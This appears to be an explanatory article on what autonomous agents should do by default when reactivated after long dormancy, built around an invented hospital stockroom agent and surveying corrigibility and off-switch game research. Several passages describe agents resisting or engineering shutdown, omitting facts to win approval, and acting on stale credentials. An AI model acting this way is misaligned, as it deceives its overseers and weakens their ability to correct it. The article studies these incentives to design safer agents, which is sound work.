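# What an autonomous agent should do by default when reactivated after long inactivity

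## What changes while an agent is inactive

An autonomous agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each one. It reads data, chooses an action, carries it out through other software or machinery, and checks the result. Some agents run for minutes, while others hold a task for months, and some of those stop for a long time before starting again. Dormancy is a long period in which an agent neither acts nor observes, and reactivation is the moment it resumes operation. Its instructions, permissions and beliefs then all date from before the gap, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do with them.

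An agent keeps more than its memories while it is inactive. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on stored state, counts task ledgers, permissions, credentials and open commitments as part of that state. The surveyed works deal more with how agents accumulate and retrieve such state than with how to govern or revoke it.

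### An invented example and the basic terms

In an invented example, a hospital runs a stockroom agent that orders supplies from outside firms and drives motorised shelving units along rails in the floor. The stockroom manager tells it to restock for the winter. The agent empties one bay to make room and sends the supplier the first half of the order, for gloves. Before it can send the second half, for infusion tubing, a server fault takes it offline, and nobody restarts it. Fourteen months later, a technician restores the old server for an unrelated reason and the agent starts up. Its credential for the ordering system still works. The manager has left the hospital, but the agent's memory has no record of this.

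A principal is the person or body on whose behalf, and under whose authority, the agent acts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word in nearly this sense. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses it more broadly, for any entity whose authority or accountability matters when an agent calls a tool, and arranges these entities in layers. The two layers that matter in the stockroom are the human user who asks for the work (the manager) and the organisation that deploys the agent (the hospital).

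The last mission is the task the agent was carrying out when it went dormant, here the winter restocking. The mandate is the authority the principal gave the agent to pursue a task, including its scope and any time limit. The manager set no end date, though the word "winter" suggests one. A credential is the technical token or key that lets the agent act, and it can expire before or after the mandate does. Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a particular request. Stale authority is permission that still works technically although the circumstances that justified it have ended.

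Reconfirmation is a new decision to let the agent proceed, made by a principal who is entitled to decide and knows the present circumstances. A quick "yes, carry on" from someone who wrongly thinks the order is only a week old would not count. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept, and not obstruct, correction or shutdown by its principal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2014) contrasts this disposition with the default incentives of rational agents to resist.

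### A long gap and a brief pause

Most pauses in an agent's activity raise no problem, but the risk grows as the premises behind an instruction stop holding. The winter order depends on many unwritten premises, including that the supplier still trades, the wards still use that tubing, the budget is open, and no one else has placed the same order. Suppose there are 20 such premises, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing in any given month. The chance that all 20 still hold is nearly 99 percent after a weekend, but about 6 percent (0.99 to the power of 280) after 14 months.

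Those numbers are made up, and the premises are not really independent, since a single event such as a hospital merger can make several of them false at once. The chance that they all still hold is therefore higher than 6 percent, perhaps much higher, but it still falls as time passes. After a weekend, an agent can reasonably assume that nothing relevant has changed unless it sees a sign to the contrary, but after 14 months it should expect that something has, without knowing which premise failed.

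No fixed number of days separates the two cases. Contracts, budgets and staff rotas often run for a year, so 14 months of inactivity will usually include at least one renewal date for each. But passing a single date can be enough. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who books a health check for May 6 through an assistant, which stores a note about fasting beforehand. By June 5 the note is unchanged, but the appointment has passed and no record shows whether the user attended, missed or moved it. Su and colleagues call this state "passed-unresolved", and the models they tested often still treated the appointment as upcoming. The gloves are in the same state, since they were due more than a year ago and the agent has no record of their arrival.

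### Four kinds of change

While an agent is inactive, the world may change, and so may the principal's wishes or identity, the agent's permission, and the agent's own software and memory. Each of these four can change without the others and calls for a different check, so it helps to consider them separately.

Suppose only the world has changed. The manager still has her job and her authority, she still wants a full stockroom, and the agent's software is unchanged. But the hospital has bought new infusion pumps with a different connector. The tubing in the unsent half of the order doesn't fit them, and the agent's memory contains nothing about pumps.

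*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) reproduces this situation in a controlled test of agents that inherit a store of memories. The agent has a one-line memory derived from an archived record from day 31, and it makes its decision on day 79. In one version of the test, a second record supersedes the first on day 68. In the other, there is no second record. The memory is identical in both versions and links correctly to its original source. The study defines staleness as a relation between the memory and the current record, so an agent cannot detect it by rereading its own memory and has to check the current record. This is easy in the test because one request to the archive always returns the correction. The stockroom agent has no archive entry connecting its tubing order to the new pumps, so it would first have to think of asking about pumps.

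The principal can also change while the world stays the same. Suppose the hospital has the same pumps and its purchasing rules still allow the order, but the manager has left and her successor prefers small weekly deliveries because bulk stock goes out of date on the shelf. Or suppose the manager is still there but changed her mind a month after the server fault, when the agent wasn't running and couldn't be told. The two cases look the same to the agent but need different remedies. The address in the agent's memory still leads to the right person if the manager changed her mind, but if she left, a message to it reaches nobody, or someone who can no longer speak for the hospital. In the terms of Surapani and colleagues, her departure leaves the human user layer vacant and the deploying organisation unchanged.

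An agent's permission can lapse while everyone's wishes stay the same. Suppose the hospital moved all large purchases to a central office in the sixth month. The manager still wants the tubing, the wards still need it, and the ordering system still accepts the agent's credential because nobody revoked it. Ding and colleagues include cached credentials that still grant access after their owner meant them to lapse in their list of typical hazards of stored state. Surapani and colleagues use "authorization decay" to mean authority that becomes stale or excessive as a task progresses. The reverse also happens. If the credential expired in the third month and the hospital never withdrew the mandate, the agent is still authorized to order the tubing but can't.

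Ending a permission does not cancel what the agent already did under it. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes test cases for agents that act on both digital and physical systems. In one, someone revokes an agent's grant and replaces the agent with a successor that has no fresh grant, while a commitment from the earlier period is still active. To pass, the system must refuse the successor's action until fresh authority exists and keep the old commitment visible. The gloves are such a commitment, since the hospital may owe the supplier for them even if the agent is never allowed to order anything again.

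Other people may also have changed the agent itself during its 14 months of inactivity. A vendor may have replaced the language model it runs on. The technician may have restored its memory from a backup made two weeks before the fault, in which case the agent has no record of sending the glove order and will send it again if it resumes where that memory ends. This could happen even if the manager's wishes, the stock on the shelves and the purchasing rules had not changed.

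*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats this as a separate problem. It argues that a user authorises a model together with its instructions, memory, tools and arrangements for delegating work. A change in any of these can make an old grant stale, because the user evaluated only the earlier version. Zhang and Zhang propose that every grant list the changes it survives. Any other change would suspend the grant before the next consequential action, even a small one. They also describe the opposite case, in which the agent stays the same but the task moves into a phase with heavier consequences, as when a coding agent goes from editing and testing code to publishing it. In the stockroom, the corresponding step is from drafting the tubing order to sending it, and the fault occurred just before that step.

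Of the four changes, only the change of principal is certain in the stockroom case, and the reader knows about it but the agent does not. The agent can learn from a clock that 14 months have passed, but not what happened in that time.

### Why the agent needs a default

A reactivated agent can ask someone what to do, but an answer may take minutes if a technician is watching the screen, or weeks if the message goes to someone who has left. The agent keeps running in the meantime. If its designers never considered reactivation, its default behavior will come from ordinary code, such as a job queue that retries unfinished jobs.

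Doing nothing is a choice with consequences. If the stockroom agent sends no order, the hospital gets no tubing from it, and whether that matters depends on who took over the purchasing. Anthropic tells its models that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe". In the same document it calls the "null action" rarely harmful, but there it is discussing a model that stops because Anthropic has asked it to. When a principal requests a stop, at least one person knows about it and can deal with the consequences, whereas nobody would be watching if the stockroom agent stopped.

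An agent may also have left a task half done when it became inactive. Anthropic compares its model to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. The stockroom agent can no longer decline beforehand, because the bay is empty and half the order has gone out.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* separates three responses that block an action. The system denies the action when the grant is stale or revoked, and escalates it when present authority is insufficient but someone could approve it. It holds the action when a necessary fact is missing but worth waiting for. A hold differs from sitting idle because it must have a condition that ends it, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if the deadline passes.

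### The four defaults

A default applies from start-up until the agent first gets an informed answer from someone authorized to give one. The next paragraphs describe four possible defaults in their pure form and what the stockroom agent would do in its first hour under each.

The agent can halt until a human reconfirms, sending no orders and moving no shelves, regardless of stock levels. It writes to the manager's address and, if its contact list allows, to the hospital's purchasing office to report what it was doing, when it stopped and what remains undone.

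The agent can continue its last mission. Nobody withdrew the manager's instruction and the credential still works, so the agent sends the tubing order and resumes moving shelves to finish preparing the bay. By the end of the hour, the supplier has received the complete order 14 months late, and the agent is waiting for deliveries.

The agent can act on inferred goals. It considers what the winter order was for and concludes that the hospital wanted never to run short of basic supplies. It then counts the stock, reads recent usage figures, and works out what the hospital needs today to meet that goal. If it comes across the new pumps, it may stop ordering the old tubing and order a type that fits them, even though no one told it to buy that type.

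Alternatively, the agent can keep working without waiting for a reply but take only minimal-impact actions, which change little and are easy to undo. It counts stock, saves the unsent half of the order as a draft, and posts a notice that one item is running low. It does not move the shelving, because a moving unit could trap a person, and it does not send the supplier anything, because a purchase may be hard to reverse.

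## Halting until a human reconfirms

The first argument for halting until a principal reconfirms the mission is that the agent's information is badly out of date right after a long gap, while the people who worked through those months know which suppliers closed and which pumps the wards bought. A short exchange of messages with them can correct the agent's information more reliably than guessing can.

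The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If the stockroom agent halts when it could safely have continued, the hospital loses time only until someone replies. If it continues when it should have halted, the hospital may own a pallet of tubing that fits none of its pumps, and a later reply cannot undo the order. Halting can be the worse mistake where inaction is dangerous, as with machinery that needs constant tending.

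Halting also requires little judgement from the agent. It only has to register that a long time has passed, whereas to continue sensibly it would have to work out which of its many old premises still hold. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) expects the first version of an advanced system to contain errors and wants the system to accept human redirection anyway. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a setting in which a machine learns what a person wants by observing and interacting with them.) According to MIRI's summary of the argument, obedience to a shutdown command should depend on something like one small verified module rather than on everything the system believes and values. Such a module could be a start-up check that compares the date of the last log entry with today's date and blocks all orders if they are too far apart.

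### What corrigibility requires at reactivation

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical agent that has a shutdown button and maximises a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. The programmers' first attempt at writing down their goals may be wrong. The paper sets five conditions that the agent's overall utility function must meet, and each has a consequence at reactivation.

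1. The function must reward shutting down when someone presses the button. Someone may have sent the stockroom agent a stop order while it was offline, so it has to read its waiting messages before it does anything else.
2. It must not reward preventing the press. The agent may not send the tubing order first and its report afterwards, when a refusal would come too late.
3. It must not reward causing the press. An agent with an awkward half-finished job may not raise a false alarm so that someone switches it off.
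4. It must reward building other agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too. If the stockroom agent had started a helper program before the fault, it should find out whether the helper kept running and make sure that people can stop it.
5. In all other respects the agent should pursue the goals its programmers wrote down. Nobody has pressed the button, so the winter order goes ahead.

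The fifth condition makes it hard to derive halting from corrigibility. An agent could meet all five conditions and still send the tubing order within a minute of starting up, as long as it would have stopped if someone had told it to.

A better basis for halting is the informal description of a corrigible agent that Soares and colleagues give before their formal conditions. Such an agent accepts correction, does not deceive its programmers, preserves their ability to correct it, and tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. The stockroom agent's main safety measure was a manager who read its messages and could object, and after 14 months that measure is broken. The agent should therefore report this and hold back until somebody is watching again. But this argument only supports waiting for an overseer who could stop the agent, whereas reconfirmation also requires someone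 to decide that the order should go ahead.

In 2015 nobody knew of a utility function that met all five conditions. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a procedure that converts nearly any goal into a version that accepts correction. Hudson reports that the converted goal meets every condition except the one on building other agents, which an extension covers. Hudson illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has to reach a target on a small grid. Its path crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designers do nothing, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If they forbid refusals, it makes a detour to press the button, and if they reward acceptance, it goes out of its way to trigger requests.

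Hudson's solution scores each action by what it would have been worth if the agent had refused the request to stop at no cost, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent then gains nothing by disabling the requests, because its score is already calculated as if no request could stop it. It walks straight to the target and stops if a request arrives. A stockroom agent with this design would stop if the hospital told it to, but it would have no reason to ask the hospital whether to continue.

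### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason for asking. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a range of estimates. The robot aims to do what is best for the human and moves first, choosing among three options.

- It can act at once, which is worth the average of its estimates, written E[U].
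- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then allows the action or switches the robot off.

A rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and otherwise switches the robot off, so the human receives max(U, 0). Waiting is therefore worth the average of this, E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0, and waiting is at least as good as either of the other two options.

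The size of the advantage depends on what the robot would have done without asking. Asking prevents harmful actions if the robot would otherwise have acted, and allows good ones if it would otherwise have switched off. Asking is strictly better than either alternative whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

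They also distinguish a human switching the robot off from a bolt of lightning doing so, because only the human's choice is evidence about U. The server fault in the stockroom was like the lightning, so the agent should not treat it as a judgment on the winter order. But the 14 months in which nobody restarted the server are weak evidence that the hospital managed without the agent, or that nobody remembered it existed.

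The result holds only if the robot is uncertain about U. If the robot is sure that the order is worth 10, acting and waiting for a flawless human both give 10, so it has no reason to prefer either. If the human might wrongly refuse, waiting is worse. The human's answers must also depend on U. If the human approves a fixed share of proposals regardless of merit, waiting is worth only that share of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler cannot judge how well it is driving.

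"The Off-Switch Game" models a person who is less reliable than a flawless human but more reliable than a toddler, and who errs mostly when little is at stake. Whether the robot should wait for such a person depends on how unsure the robot is compared with how often the person errs. Dormancy should make an agent less sure, and so more willing to ask. But if the agent reloads "order the tubing" from memory as a settled fact, the gap has not changed its estimates, and under this model it has no reason to wait.

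### Later versions of the game

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players and the human in that analysis sometimes erred at random. They replaced this human with a rational one who, with some probability, wants what is good for them and otherwise wants the exact opposite. This let them drop the earlier assumptions about the shape of the robot's beliefs and the pattern of human error. In their version, the value of waiting is a gain minus a loss. The gain is the probability that the action is good, times the probability that the human approves a good action, times its average benefit. The loss is the probability that the action is bad, times the probability that the human approves a bad action, times its average harm.

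Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, found it artificial to model an error-prone person as someone who seeks their own harm. In their model, the human first sends the robot a message listing choices between pairs of options, which the robot uses to estimate the human's preferences. The robot then acts, does nothing or defers. Deferring is always optimal when the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, and never optimal when the human makes errors and the robot is certain. When the human makes errors and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on how much error and uncertainty there is. This agrees with the 2016 result, but when Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for communication, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

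They also simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. A stored instruction resembles the single best estimate because it records what the manager wanted but not how doubtful that has become.

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0. Running new code loses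 5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the machine, and gains 5 on version 2.0.

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking, because little can go wrong, and waits only when the code is new. So when each side has information the other lacks, waiting for the human is not always best, even if the human is rational.

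A reactivated agent is in that position. It knows about the glove order and the empty bay, and the hospital's staff know about the pumps. Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. This supports having the stockroom agent report the sent and unsent halves of the order and the state of the shelves, rather than only ask for permission. Partial reports are less dependable. Garber and colleagues show that allowing limited communication can even make the best policy defer less often.

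### Adding silence and delay

In all these games the human answers every time, but a reactivated agent may be writing to an address that nobody reads. Even if somebody does read it, waiting for an answer has drawbacks. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, include the person's time and effort and the robot's idle time. They describe a household robot that, before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate, asks whether it should shut off. Such a robot would be practically useless, even though it would do nothing its owner disliked.

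The following example, with invented numbers, adds both features to the off-switch game. Completing the old order is worth +10 if the hospital still needs it and −5 if it does not. With probability q, someone who knows the facts answers and decides correctly. If no one answers, the order lapses and is worth 0. Waiting subtracts 1 from the payoff whether or not anyone answers. The expected value of waiting is therefore 10 times q times the probability that the hospital still needs the order, minus 1.

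| Situation | Chance that the order is good | Value if it is bad | Chance of an answer (q) | Acting | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before dormancy | 95% | −5 | 0.9 | 9.25 | 7.55 |
| After dormancy, principal easy to reach | 60% | −5 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| After dormancy, principal hard to reach | 60% | −5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| After dormancy, hard to reach, worse outcome | 60% | −20 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 2.0 |

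Before dormancy, the agent should work without asking. An answer could prevent a loss of 5 in only 5 percent of cases, so it is worth 0.25, which is less than the loss from asking. After dormancy, the agent is wrong in 40 percent of cases, so the same answer is worth 2.0. If the principal is still easy to reach, asking is then slightly better than proceeding.

But the manager may also have left during the gap that made the agent less sure. If q is 0.5, half of the good orders lapse because nobody replies, and the expected value is 4.0 for acting and 2.0 for asking. Whenever q is below about 0.83, an agent that went by expected value would send the order without asking.

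The last row of the table changes only the harm. If the harm from a bad order is 20, perhaps because the wrong tubing reaches a patient, acting loses 2 on average and waiting gains 2, even though half the messages go unanswered. With these figures, waiting beats acting at any q, but if q is below about 0.17, the agent would do better to drop the order without asking anyone. Dormancy makes asking more valuable but also makes an answer less likely, so halting has the higher expected value only when the possible harm is large or the principal is easy to reach.

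### Halting as a fixed rule

These calculations all use the agent's own estimate that the order is 60 percent likely to be good, and dormancy makes that estimate doubtful too. Suppose the true figure is 30 percent. With the smaller harm and a q of 0.5, acting is then worth −0.5 and waiting 0.5, so an agent that calculated correctly from its own estimate would still make the wrong choice, and nothing in its memory would reveal the error. The small verified module that Carey prefers avoids this problem, because a rule to halt after a long gap does not use the estimate.

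Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), works out a stricter form of this idea. The agent has scores for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Deferring has the most weight and the task the least, with gaps so wide that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. The agent therefore waits whenever it can, however likely the order is to be good. It also prefers waiting to switching itself off, so it stays available to receive an answer.

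Nayebi shows that an agent can be perfectly deferential and still leave people worse off. The proof that people benefit on average also assumes that the human is vigilant, switching the agent off whenever stopping has the higher expected value, and that stopping is not itself harmful on average. A hospital where nobody reads the agent's messages does not meet the first assumption. So the fixed rule protects against the agent's bad estimates, but it still depends on someone being there to answer.

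### When nobody answers

An agent that waits forever for a reply from an address nobody reads has abandoned the task without telling anyone. It can instead treat silence as evidence that nobody is reading. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that someone reads the manager's old address, and an 80 percent chance that a reader would reply within a week. After one silent week, the chance that anyone reads the address falls to about 17 percent, and after two it falls to about 4 percent. If an answer is worth 6, as in the 60 percent case above, and each week of delay subtracts 1, the expected value of waiting is 1.4 for the first week and −0.2 for the second, so the agent should write to a different address after one week.

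Having more contacts also raises q. If the agent can reach three offices, each with an independent 50 percent chance of replying, the chance of at least one reply is 87.5 percent. Waiting is then worth 4.25, just above the 4.0 for acting. In practice the chances are not independent, because a reorganisation that closes one office may well close another. The agent also has to know which of the three are authorised to answer for the hospital. Still, designers can do more to make halting workable by keeping the contact list current than by changing how the agent reasons.

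Some designers would let the agent proceed if nobody objects by a deadline. With a loss of 5 and a q of 0.5, this policy is worth 4.0, the same as acting at once and twice as much as holding. With a loss of 20, it is worth 1, against 2 for holding. Expected value can therefore favour treating silence as consent when the harm is modest. The objection is that silence after a long dormancy is most likely when the manager has left and the address is dead, so the agent would act when nobody can stop it. This policy amounts to continuing the last mission after a delay, whereas an agent that halts keeps holding after the deadline.

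### Approval without judgement

A reply helps only if the person sending it has thought about the question. In the off-switch game, waiting for a human who approves everything is worth exactly E[U], the same as acting. If the delay does any harm, asking such a person is worse than not asking. In the illustration with a loss of 5, waiting for an automatic "yes" that is certain to come gives 3.0, while acting without it gives 4.0. The hospital also ends up with a record of approval for an order that nobody considered.

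By Wängberg and colleagues' formula, asking a principal who is certain to answer and approves every good order is worthwhile only if the principal also rejects more than half of the bad ones. A busy purchasing clerk may not manage that when the item and supplier are familiar, and frequent renewal requests make it even less likely.

The agent can improve the odds by asking a question that can't be answered with "yes", such as which infusion pumps the wards now use. It should also keep the request short. Freedman and Gleave expect people to judge a long conditional plan less accurately than a single step, and an agent that accounts for this has more reason to disregard their answers. But if it asks about each step separately, it behaves like the robot with the mug. For the stockroom, one question about the tubing and another about the gloves would be a reasonable compromise.

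Freedman and Gleave also show why the agent should offer more than two answers. They consider a robot with two possible actions and 100 rounds in which to use them. It proposes one action, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly infers that this action was bad, but the other might be good and 99 rounds remain, so the robot concludes that it should ignore the order and stay on. A third answer, which tells the robot to drop the proposal but keep running, removes the conflict. The hospital's staff also need separate answers for "don't buy the tubing" and "stop altogether", or the agent may treat an order to stop as a refusal of the purchase.

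### The incentive to obtain a yes

An agent that needs approval to proceed has a reason to get it. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this for their shutdown button. Their agent receives one score if nobody presses the button and another if somebody presses it and the agent shuts down. If the score for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept some loss to make a press less likely, for example by deceiving its programmers. If the score is too high, it will accept some loss to bring the press about, and might even do harm deliberately to alarm its programmers into switching it off.

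A request for reconfirmation creates the same two branches. Suppose the stockroom agent values a completed order at 10, whether or not the tubing fits anything, and an abandoned one at 0. A full report wins approval 60 percent of the time, and a report that omits the 14 months wins it 90 percent of the time. The agent therefore gains 3 points on average by omitting them. It would gain as much from any other change that raised the odds equally, such as asking the technician, who knows nothing about tubing, when it could ask the purchasing office.

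Soares and colleagues think that penalising deception leads the agent to look for ways of misleading people that fall outside the definition of deception. Nayebi's truthfulness score has such a gap, because the agent earns it when every sentence it sends is true, and a report that omits the 14 months can meet that condition. Soares and colleagues also consider setting the two scores equal, so that the agent gains nothing by steering towards either branch. This works in their simple example. But a corrigible agent should keep the channel for answers working, and an agent that is indifferent to the answer has no reason of its own to do so.

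The incentive disappears if the agent shares the human's goals, as the robot in the off-switch game does. That robot has reason to seek an informed answer, because an uninformed one might lead it to do harm. But this assumes that the designers have already built an agent that pursues the human's interests, which Hudson calls a difficult open problem. A more modest precaution is to have simple code write the request instead of the agent. The code can use the logs to fill in a fixed form with the date of the last activity, the length of the gap, the open commitments and the exact action that a "yes" would authorize, then send it to a fixed list of offices.

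### What a halted agent still does

An agent that halts still has to put itself and anything it controls into a stable condition, establish what time it is, contact its principal, and then wait. The Rosetta spacecraft did all of this on 20 January 2014. The European Space Agency (ESA) had sent it to study a comet and put it into hibernation on 8 June 2011, because part of the route was too far from the Sun for it to power itself fully. Engineers pointed its solar arrays at the Sun and set it spinning once a minute for stability. They left only the computer and several heaters running, and for 31 months no one could steer or query the spacecraft.

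Rosetta's computer already held the steps for its return from hibernation. ESA's *How Rosetta wakes up from deep space hibernation* (2013) and *The most important alarm clock in the solar system* describe most of the sequence, and *Series of automatic manoeuvres*, from the French space agency CNES, adds that the antenna turned.

1. At 10:00 GMT a timer that had run throughout the hibernation started the procedure.
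2. The star trackers, which the spacecraft uses to orient itself, warmed up for about six hours.
3. The thrusters fired and stopped the spin.
4. The spacecraft adjusted its position slightly so that the solar arrays faced the Sun.
5. It turned its main antenna towards Earth.
6. It put itself into safe mode, a basic level of operation, and sent a signal.

Mission control sent no command during these hours. ESA's Q&A on the event says that the controllers only listened, and that the spacecraft would not transmit until the procedure had reached a set stage. Ground stations in Goldstone and Canberra picked up the signal at 18:18 GMT, in what ESA described as the first window for contact. ESA's *Rosetta wide awake as check-up continues* (2014) reports that the spacecraft stayed in safe mode while flight controllers began a series of health checks. It did not set off for the comet by itself. The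 operations manager, Andrea Accomazzo, told reporters, "Now it's up to us to drive it to the comet" (IBTimes UK, *Signal from Rosetta Space Probe Returns to ESA*).

Some of these steps were consequential, since firing thrusters uses fuel and a mistake could have left the arrays facing away from the Sun. But without them Rosetta could not have reached its principal. Its engineers had also written the sequence before the gap and explicitly authorized it for use on waking, so the spacecraft did not have to infer what they would have wanted.

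The stockroom agent needs a similar sequence on a smaller scale. To stabilise, it checks whether the fault left a shelving unit halfway along its rail. If so, it keeps the motor off and reports the unit's position. It checks its clock against an outside source, because a restored server may start with the wrong date, and then compares the time with the last entry in its log. It reads the messages that arrived during the gap in case one of them is a stop order. It then sends its report without placing any orders or moving any shelves.

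ESA chose the date of Rosetta's reactivation, and a room full of people was waiting for the signal, so q was close to 1 unless the spacecraft had failed. The stockroom agent stopped because of a fault and started again because of an unrelated repair, so its designers have to plan for a reactivation that nobody expects. They need to give it a contact list that names offices as well as people, and set a deadline for the hold. If the deadline passes without a reply, the agent can leave its report on the screen where the technician will see it, then shut down without sending the order.

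## Continuing the last mission

The stockroom agent has evidence of only one thing its manager wanted, the winter restocking, which nobody has cancelled. Halting would disregard that evidence. If the agent drops the task or replaces it with one better suited to the present, it is guessing at her wishes, whereas an agent that continues can point to her instruction. Whether an instruction loses force with age is a separate question.

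Other people may also have planned around the job. The wards may keep little tubing of their own because they expect the stockroom to have it. Anthropic argues more generally that businesses need confidence that its Claude models will follow their instructions before they can build automated processes on them. It also considers a model overcautious if it checks in more than a simple task requires. But it doesn't want its models to take actions that could do severe or irreversible harm, even on request, so it does not treat reliance as a reason to finish every job.

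Some jobs, like the surgeon's operation, are also dangerous to leave half done. If the agent had cancelled the hospital's standing order with one supplier but not yet placed the replacement order with another, halting would leave the hospital without a supplier. The tubing is a weaker case, because the gloves are usable without it. The case for finishing also weakens with time. Over 14 months the staff will have noticed an empty bay and put something in it, and an agent that goes back to clearing the bay may undo what they did.

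An agent that continues its last mission is easy to plan around, because anyone who has read its task list knows what it will do when it restarts. It is more predictable than an agent that works out new goals for itself, but no more predictable than one that halts. The task list also doesn't let people predict the effects of the agent's actions. The manager could have foreseen that a restarted agent would order tubing, but not that the tubing would no longer fit the pumps.

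### How present software resumes a run

Several companies sell software that continues an interrupted job, mainly to handle crashes and waits of days or weeks. Engineers call this durable execution. LangChain's *Durable execution*, part of the documentation for its agent framework, LangGraph, defines it as saving progress at key points so that a process can pause and resume where it stopped, even a week later. AWS (2025) launched a version that can suspend a run for up to a year, and Temporal advertises workflows that run for years. These are vendors' accounts of their own products, so they are good evidence of what the software is designed to do but only weak evidence of its reliability.

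The details vary, but at Temporal and AWS a run goes through four stages.

1. The software saves the result of each step when the step finishes. Temporal keeps an ordered log that includes timers, completed calls to outside services and incoming messages.
2. It suspends the run. The process stops and the log stays in storage.
3. It restores the run by starting the program again from the beginning and feeding it the log. At each finished step the program receives the stored result and does not repeat the work. Mistral's *Events* describes the same procedure for that AI company's product.
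4. It resumes at the first step that has no stored result.

Suppose the stockroom agent ran on such a system. Before the fault, it had counted the tubing, compared the count with the winter target and sent the glove order. When it restarts, it gets the 14-month-old count and the supplier's old confirmation from the log, so it doesn't recount the tubing or reorder the gloves. It then reaches the tubing order, which has no result in the log, and sends it.

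Temporal has developers read even the time from the recorded history during replay, because a program that used the current date might take a different path and no longer match its log. If the agent had checked before the fault whether it was still winter, the replay would return the old answer. To get a current answer, the developer has to place the check after the last saved step.

| What the restored agent has | What nobody has rechecked |
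|---|---|
| The plan to restock for winter | Whether the hospital still wants it |
| The old stock count | What is on the shelves today |
| The supplier's confirmation of the gloves | Whether the gloves arrived |
| The type of tubing to order | Whether it fits the wards' pumps |

Reusing old results is meant to stop an agent from doing the same thing twice. Pydantic, which makes tools for building agents, gives the example of a run that restarts without saved state and issues a second refund. Saved state does not eliminate the risk. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) re-runs a tool call that failed partway, and ADK's *Resume stopped agents* tells developers to protect purchases against duplication. If the supplier had accepted the glove order a moment before the server failed, the log might hold no result for it and the agent would order the gloves again.

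Saved state can also help an agent remember its progress more accurately. *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes an agent that guides a new employee through joining a company and is inactive for days while the employee signs documents or waits for a laptop. Saboo and Dong report that models resuming from a long chat history after such a pause often invent intermediate steps, including approvals that nobody gave. Their agent instead reads its current step from a stored record. In one test, it remembered the employee's details and made the right next calls after a simulated 48-hour wait. Neither test they describe covers an employee who withdraws during the wait, and none of the six stages in the agent's plan allows for it.

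### The limits vendors set

Some products do limit how long a run can last. AWS's *Basic concepts* gives a default limit of 24 hours and a maximum of 366 days, and time spent waiting counts towards the limit. The tubing order would therefore have timed out, unless someone had paused the run and chosen not to count the paused time. But AWS also deletes a finished run's log, after 14 days by default and 90 at most. The agent would restart with no tubing order to send and, unless the hospital kept a separate log, no record of the gloves.

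Akka's *How does an agent wait days for a human decision?* describes a deadline for approvals, after which an undecided request either goes to a wider group or expires. Akka keeps the list of approvers as it stood when the run paused, so that later changes to permissions cannot widen it unnoticed. This is sensible over three days, but over 14 months it could leave the departed manager on the list and her successor off it. The deadline would have to be much shorter than the dormancy to prevent that.

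Cloudflare's Think framework automatically continues or retries a turn, meaning the model's work on one message, if the platform interrupts it. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* suggests checking the turn's start time and not continuing if it was more than a few minutes ago. Developers have to add this check themselves, and Cloudflare remarks that the developers of most applications never consult the page that explains it. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK adds background sub-agents and a unified turn entry point* (2026) describes extending continuation to helper agents, which can now keep running after the turn that started them ends. Developers can set a time limit for these helpers.

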